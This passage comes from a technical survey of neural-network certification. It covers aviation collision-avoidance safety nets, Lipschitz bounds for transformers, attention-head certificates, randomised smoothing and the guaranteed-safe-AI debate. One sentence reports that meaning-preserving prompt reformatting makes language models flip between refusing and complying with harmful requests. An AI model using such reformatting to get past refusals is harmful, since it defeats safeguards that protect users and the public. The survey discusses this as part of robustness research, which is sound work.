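The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and in flight the system moves each input to the nearest one. Neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart, and neighbouring distances are up to 8,000 feet apart at long range. The original table interpolates between its entries, so the two systems can give different advice between grid points. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover continuous regions, which gives a stronger guarantee but requires a solver to prove it.

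Running the network on every grid point tests the real floating-point program, so nobody has to model rounding, as they would with a solver. This advantage holds only if the program and processor are the ones used on the aircraft. Repeating the VCAS check at 46 microseconds per point would take about half an hour. Even a processor 100 times slower would finish in two days, so there is little reason to check only on a workstation.

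The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed to embed the ACAS Xu table, and the HCAS safety net is almost 1,000 times smaller than that. But HCAS is a much smaller problem than ACAS Xu. It has about 2.2 million grid points, and because the safety net moves every input to one of them, a plain array with one byte per point would give exactly the same advice. The array would take up 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the array would take up 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the array to 17 MiB.

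Compression matters more for the real system than for their demonstration, which they state clearly addresses a reduced problem. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. They estimate that the full range would give about 1.2 billion points per network. If the networks still got 99.65% of these right, each would leave about 4.2 million exceptions. At 21 bytes per exception, for five inputs and an advisory, the exceptions for 40 networks would take up about 3.5 GB. A production version would therefore need better networks or much more compact storage.

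Christensen and colleagues also map the safety net to EASA's objectives. Their strongest case is LM-04, because every allowed input has been checked. The gap between performance in development and in operation is therefore zero and needs no statistical limit. The check also covers requirements-based verification in LM-10 and IMP-11, if the requirement is to match the table at the grid points.

The researchers also count the stability objective, LM-12, which is harder to accept. Near a boundary between "turn left" and "turn right" in the table, a little sensor noise can change the advice, even in a system that matches the table perfectly. They also use the same data for training and testing, while EASA asks for a test set that shares no data with the training set in safety-related applications. Their reason is sound, since the test set contains every possible input and leaves nothing to generalise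 to. But EASA would still have to accept this departure, and the mapping is the researchers' own, not a decision by EASA.

### Low-criticality functions and backup planners

DO-178C requires much less for Level D software, whose failure has only minor effects. Cofer explains that developers treat this software largely as a black box. They test it against its requirements, with very little evidence about the implementation and none about unintended functions. The objectives that a network fails at higher levels, such as tracing code to detailed requirements, mostly do not apply. Cofer suggests adding only a definition of the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the network and how the developers trained it.

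Christensen and colleagues cite work by other teams that extends conventional processes to Level C for selected applications, including a classifier for runway signs. They regard standard verification as insufficient above that level. The low-criticality route takes little work because it has few requirements. It gives no guarantee about small perturbations, and developers cannot reuse its evidence for a more critical application of the same network.

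For more critical functions, a conventional system can monitor the network. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route. A monitor predicts the aircraft's position along each route and the positions of other aircraft, and a selector switches to the backup route if the network's appears unsafe. The team also tested the system with a network it had deliberately made defective.

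With such a design, developers have to verify the monitor, the selector and the backup planner instead of the network, and they can build and verify these in the usual way. But the backup has to be a second planner good enough to fly with, and the monitor has to recognise an unsafe route early enough for the backup to work. Goodloe's point about run-time monitors also applies here, since a monitor can check a predicted route but not whether a detector has missed a runway.

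## Guarantees out of reach for large models

The aviation trials used small networks, but size alone does not rule out proof. LipNeXt, an image classifier with about two billion parameters, has Lipschitz certificates. No language model has comparable certificates, even at a tenth of that size. Language models differ from LipNeXt in their architecture, their inputs, what people expect of them and often the arithmetic they run on, and each difference creates a separate obstacle to certification.

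### Why attention has no global constant

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector. Their characteristic layer, attention, computes a weighted average of these vectors for each token. To find the weights for one token, called the query, the layer takes a dot product between the query and every token. The softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total. Each attention layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel. Hu and colleagues considered transformers a natural way to scale up certified networks, but noted that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

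The problem already appears when each token is a single number. Leaving out the learned weights, the output for the query $x_i$ is

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_i x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_i x_j}}.$$

With three tokens, $x$, $s$ and $-s$, and $x$ as the query, every score is 0 at $x = 0$, so the tokens get equal weights and the output is 0. If $x$ rises slightly, weight moves from $-s$ to $s$. The output's slope at $x = 0$ is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}s^2$, which is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. With $s = 100$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to about 57.5.

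Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, in any dimension and any of the usual norms. Its slope contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Attention averages the tokens with weights that depend on the input, whereas a dense layer's weights are fixed after training.

A Lipschitz constant does exist if the inputs stay within a bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this restriction insignificant in practice, because real inputs are finite. However, the constant may still be too large to use. Kim and colleagues point out that it depends on the range of the inputs, and in the example, a range ten times larger makes the slope about a hundred times steeper.

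Transformers usually keep their vectors in range with layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This step can also be very steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the variance, but with a constant of $10^{-5}$ the slope can still reach $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 316$. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 blocks with two normalisations each, and these 24 normalisations alone would contribute a factor of $10^{60}$ to a product bound.

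Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer that scores tokens by their squared distance from the query instead of by a dot product. In the example with $s = 100$, the distant tokens then get almost no weight, and moving $x$ to 0.01 moves the output to only 0.01. This version has a global constant if the layer uses the same matrix for queries and for the tokens it compares them with. However, the proven bound in Euclidean distance grows with the length of the text, by a factor of about 70 from 1,000 tokens to a million.

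### Transformers with an enforced constant

LipsFormer (2023) replaced each steep component of a transformer with a gentler one, but did not limit the weights during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also removed layer normalisation and scaled down the attention scores.

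They had to change the residual connections as well, which add a layer's output to its input. If the layer has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such additions can give $2^{24}$, about 17 million. With $N$ layers, Newhouse and colleagues instead use

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{layer}(x),$$

which has a constant of at most 1 if the layer does.

Their largest models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text. The table shows how often they predicted correctly.

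| Model | Largest norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No limit | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | No limit | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model in the last row matches the ordinary transformer after training on four times as many tokens. With a constant of $10^{264}$, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about $10^{-263}$, while the smallest positive number that float32 can hold is about $10^{-45}$. The model is probably much less sensitive than the constant implies. Newhouse and colleagues take the fact that its activations, the values inside the network, stay small as a sign that the bound is loose.

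Even a bound of 10 would not certify a change of one word. The bound uses root mean square (RMS), which is a vector's Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. The model's token vectors have an RMS of at most 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart. Under this bound, replacing one word could therefore change the output scores by about 14 in RMS. If the model chooses among 50,000 tokens and the whole change falls on one score, that score moves by about 3,000.

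Smaller models on easier text do better. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Other designs fix the Lipschitz constant by construction. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites work on an attention layer with a constant of 1. But according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and Lipschitz control has so far been more useful for keeping a transformer's training stable than for certifying it.

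### One attention head at a time

A local analysis could avoid some of these problems because it needs no global constant. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies the smallest useful case, which is how far one attention head's output can move in a chosen direction when its input tokens vary.

If the query and the other tokens can all vary within boxes, the scores involve products of unknowns, and computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. A program can compute it efficiently if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids.

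It can also do so when each position in the text has a list of allowed substitutes. Suppose a substitute at position $j$ gets the unnormalised weight $w_j$ and contributes the value $h_j$, so that the output is $\sum_j w_j h_j / \sum_j w_j$. The output can reach a number $r$ exactly when some choice of substitutes makes

$$\sum_j w_j\,(h_j - r) \ge 0.$$

With the query fixed, each position has its own term, so the program picks the best substitute for each position separately. It then searches for the largest $r$ that works. With 20 positions and ten substitutes each, there are $10^{20}$ possible texts but only 200 terms to compute for each $r$. If the query can change too, the program repeats the calculation for each substitute for the query.

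This works only while each position's vector depends on that position alone. After the first attention layer, every vector can depend on all the earlier words, so the terms are no longer separate.

For continuous changes that include the query, Ataei uses a relaxation and tests it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with five short prompts. When every token could move by 0.1% of its length, the bound exceeded the worst known case by a median of 0.9% of the output's range. At 2%, the median excess was 21%. CROWN, a standard bound propagation method, was 8 to 22 times looser on the same heads, depending on how far the tokens could move. But CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per bound, while Ataei's method took a median of 22 seconds.

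Two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 141% of that length apart, so these small balls are unlikely to contain another word. The bounds also apply to only one head at a time, and combining them over a whole model would make them loose again. For example, bounding the variance inside a layer normalisation one coordinate at a time overestimates its maximum by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small.

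### Text and what it should mean

Even a perfect bound on a transformer would not determine which property to prove. A small change in an image's pixel values usually doesn't change its meaning, but changing one letter of text can turn "the runway is now clear" into "the runway is not clear". If a model has to say whether an aircraft may land, a certificate that it gives the same answer for both sentences would prove that it is wrong about one of them.

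The natural distance for text is the number of edits. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extended edit distance. One run of the model then gives a radius measured in edits. The method solves the problem of discrete inputs, but people still have to decide which edits should leave the answer unchanged.

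For very small radii, a proof may not need a Lipschitz constant. A prompt of 100 characters, with 100 possible characters at each position, has about 20,000 variants that are one insertion, deletion or replacement away. A developer can run the model on all of them. Two edits give about 200 million variants and three give more than a trillion, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A proof that a refusal survives a stated list of reformattings would address this problem, but a model that refuses every request would also meet that standard.

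Nobody has a formal definition of "truthful" or "harmless" that a prover could use. The runway detector also lacked a complete specification, but a person can usually tell whether a picture shows a runway. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next. A developer could prove that a filter removes every answer containing a word from a fixed list, but that property is not a conservative representation of "harmless" in DO-333's sense, because a harmful answer can avoid all the listed words.

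In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because developers tend to use neural networks where they cannot state a specification.

A chat model's answer is also a long series of decisions. The model adds each token it chooses to its own input, so an answer of 200 tokens would need 200 certificates. Many systems choose each token at random from the model's probabilities, so there is no single decision to certify.

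### The arithmetic of large models

Large models often run in low precision to save time and memory. Newhouse and colleagues, for example, multiplied matrices in an 8-bit floating-point format. A common 8-bit format keeps four binary digits, so one rounding can change a number by up to 1/16 of its value. Murray's repaired check, which already certified nothing in float16, would be useless in this format for any layer with 16 or more inputs. It would do better on hardware that adds the products in a wider format.

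Besides the gap in precision, Murray's theory does not cover attention, because the softmax combines all the scores instead of acting on one number at a time, and its exponentials have to be rounded.

The order of addition matters for testing too. Running a model on all 20,000 variants of a prompt shows how it behaves only under the arithmetic used in those runs. If the system schedules the additions differently the next day, a close decision may change.

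This problem affects even LipNeXt, which, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, uses reduced precision to reduce the computation needed for the orthogonality constraint. Whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on that of the final check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the architecture problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier defined by this procedure, not to the original network.

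Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the winning class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$. The vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. *Lipschitz Thinking* shows that this is another margin certificate. After the transformation $\Psi^{-1}$, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, whatever the original network is.

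For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, the winning class has a probability of 84% and the only other class has 16%. The radius is then 0.5. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary. The class wins 84% of the time if the input is one standard deviation, or 0.5, from that boundary, so the vote ties when the input moves 0.5 straight toward it.

The theorem makes almost no assumptions about the network, so it still holds when the network's arithmetic is rounded, but the implementation must produce noise close enough to a true Gaussian. Applying the theorem to text also requires a different kind of noise and a different measure of distance.

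Estimating $p_A$ takes the most computation. If the network assigns the same class to all $n$ noisy copies, we can say with confidence $1 - \alpha$ that $p_A$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a smaller probability would produce $n$ matching results with a chance below $\alpha$. At 99.9% confidence, unanimous results give the following radii.

| Runs of the network | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
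|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | $1.50\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | $2.46\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | $3.81\,\sigma$ |
| 24 million | 99.99997% | $5.00\,\sigma$ |

At 10 milliseconds per run, 100,000 runs take about 17 minutes for one input. A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius without more runs, but the network then has to recognise noisier images, so the vote may be less decisive or wrong.

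### Estimating how often a network fails

Other statistical methods estimate the probability of a failure instead of ruling failures out near an input. Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems this way, following aviation's example. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and specify the inputs it applies to. The tool RoMA would then check whether the system meets that limit.

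RoMA adds random perturbations to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. It tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often that confidence would exceed a threshold. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, RoMA came within 1% of the exact probability in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

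A network that withstands random perturbations can still fail under deliberate ones, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Levy and Perl accept this limit, and their certificate covers only failures that occur by chance.

The assumption of a normal curve is a more serious weakness, because the tool uses it to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a network fails badly on one perturbation in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the remaining values may fit a normal curve that predicts one failure in a billion. The estimate would be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, and give language models with random character changes as an example.

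They call the result a definitive upper bound on the failure rate, which is too strong for an estimate that relies on a fitted curve. Without such a curve, demonstrating a very low failure rate requires an enormous sample. Levy and Perl cite a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for critical aircraft functions. Showing a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per trial, at 95% confidence, takes about three billion independent trials without a failure.

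Mangal and colleagues show that a probabilistic guarantee can be obtained without sampling. They assume a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. They aim to prove that two nearby inputs from this model will, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, satisfy the Lipschitz inequality for a chosen constant. Their algorithm divides the space of random numbers into boxes, calculates the probability of each box and computes a sound Lipschitz bound for the inputs generated from that box. A proof search could then add up the probabilities of the boxes whose bounds do not exceed the chosen constant.

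This calculation has no sampling error, but it does not scale well. Dividing the range of each of ten random numbers into ten parts gives ten billion boxes. The result describes inputs from the generative model, so a developer would also have to show that this model represents what a real camera records.

### Can a bound that sometimes fails be sound?

DO-333 gives credit only for a sound analysis, one that never declares a property true when it may be false. Randomised smoothing at 99.9% confidence does not meet this definition, since up to one certificate in a thousand may be false. An approach with 1,800 camera images could therefore have an average of up to 1.8 false certificates. RoMA is further from meeting the definition, because its error also depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

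The analysis by Mangal and colleagues could count as sound because it does not rely on chance, even though its conclusion concerns a probability. The statement "At least 99% of inputs from this generative model satisfy the inequality" can be proved as rigorously as any other mathematical statement.

A very small error probability is arguably tolerable, since a computer checking a conventional proof can also fail, for example if radiation flips a bit in its memory. In randomised smoothing, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many unanimous runs for the same radius. At that level, sampling error may matter less than the risk of a bug in the certifier.

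The definition does not allow for an error rate, so an applicant could not simply choose one. It would be safer to present randomised smoothing as an alternative method and agree the acceptable error with the authority, as Airbus did for unit proof before DO-333 existed. This is an inference from the published definition, not a ruling by the FAA or EASA.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that strong guarantees for advanced AI are attainable despite these obstacles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.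 The parts correspond roughly to DO-333's justified assumptions, formal requirements and sound analysis, so the approach depends on whether each is possible for a much more general system.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate **world model**. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. He adds that a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions. One reply is that a model can be conservative without being complete. For collision avoidance, it is enough to assume that the other aircraft could make any manoeuvre within stated limits. This reply is much weaker for a chat assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. A conservative model would have to allow almost any reaction, so very little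 could be proved.

The obstacle for the specification is the one Mangal and colleagues describe. Supporters can answer that safety requires only a list of outcomes to prevent, not a definition of everything good. An elevator limit of 20 degrees is useful even though it does not define good flying. But a proof gives no protection against a harm that nobody listed. This gap is larger for a general assistant than for an elevator, since people can use the assistant for almost anything.

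Later results support both sides of the debate about the verifier. Current methods are unlikely to prove much about the weights of a large transformer, given the bound of $10^{264}$ and the NP-hardness of certifying a single attention head. Levy and Perl add that formal verifiers need access to the weights, which companies often keep secret, though secrecy would not stop a company from verifying its own model.

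However, developers can sometimes avoid verifying the network by asking it for both an output and a proof that the output meets a requirement, then checking the proof with a small trusted program. The proof-producing solvers work this way, and it does not matter how large or unreliable the producer is. The Rocq proofs that Murray developed with AI assistants are a modest example with language models.

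Better AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but a proof does not show that the specification is right or that the world model matches the world. The case for guaranteed safety is strong where engineers can already model the effects and check the output, as with a program that must sort a list or a flight path that must avoid known obstacles. The case is weak for an assistant that answers arbitrary questions, and proofs about the assistant's network would not strengthen it.

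The table sorts the guarantees by how far each has progressed. "Proved today" means that a proof method works at large scale, which does not imply certification credit.

| Status | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proved today | An image classifier's decision stays the same within a small Euclidean ball | In exact arithmetic; needs a special architecture at large scale |
| Proved today | A smoothed classifier's decision stays the same within a ball | Holds with stated confidence; many runs per input |
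| Proved today | A limiter or filter keeps the output within a fixed range or list | Says nothing about whether the output is right |
| Proved today | An output meets a formal requirement, given a proof that a trusted program checks | Needs a formal requirement for the task |
| Small or special networks | The decision stays the same in the rounded network | Dense ReLU networks; float16 is too coarse |
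| Small or special networks | The network stays close to a given table or formula everywhere | A few numerical inputs |
| Small or special networks | A transformer has a small global Lipschitz constant | Low accuracy at 145 million parameters |
| Small or special networks | An attention head's output stays within a tight bound | One head; very small changes or listed substitutes |
| Not yet statable | A detector finds every visible runway | No formula over pixels for "visible runway" |
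| Not yet statable | A language model's answers are truthful | No formal definition that covers arbitrary questions |
| Not yet statable | A language model's answers are harmless | Harm depends on the reader and on later events |
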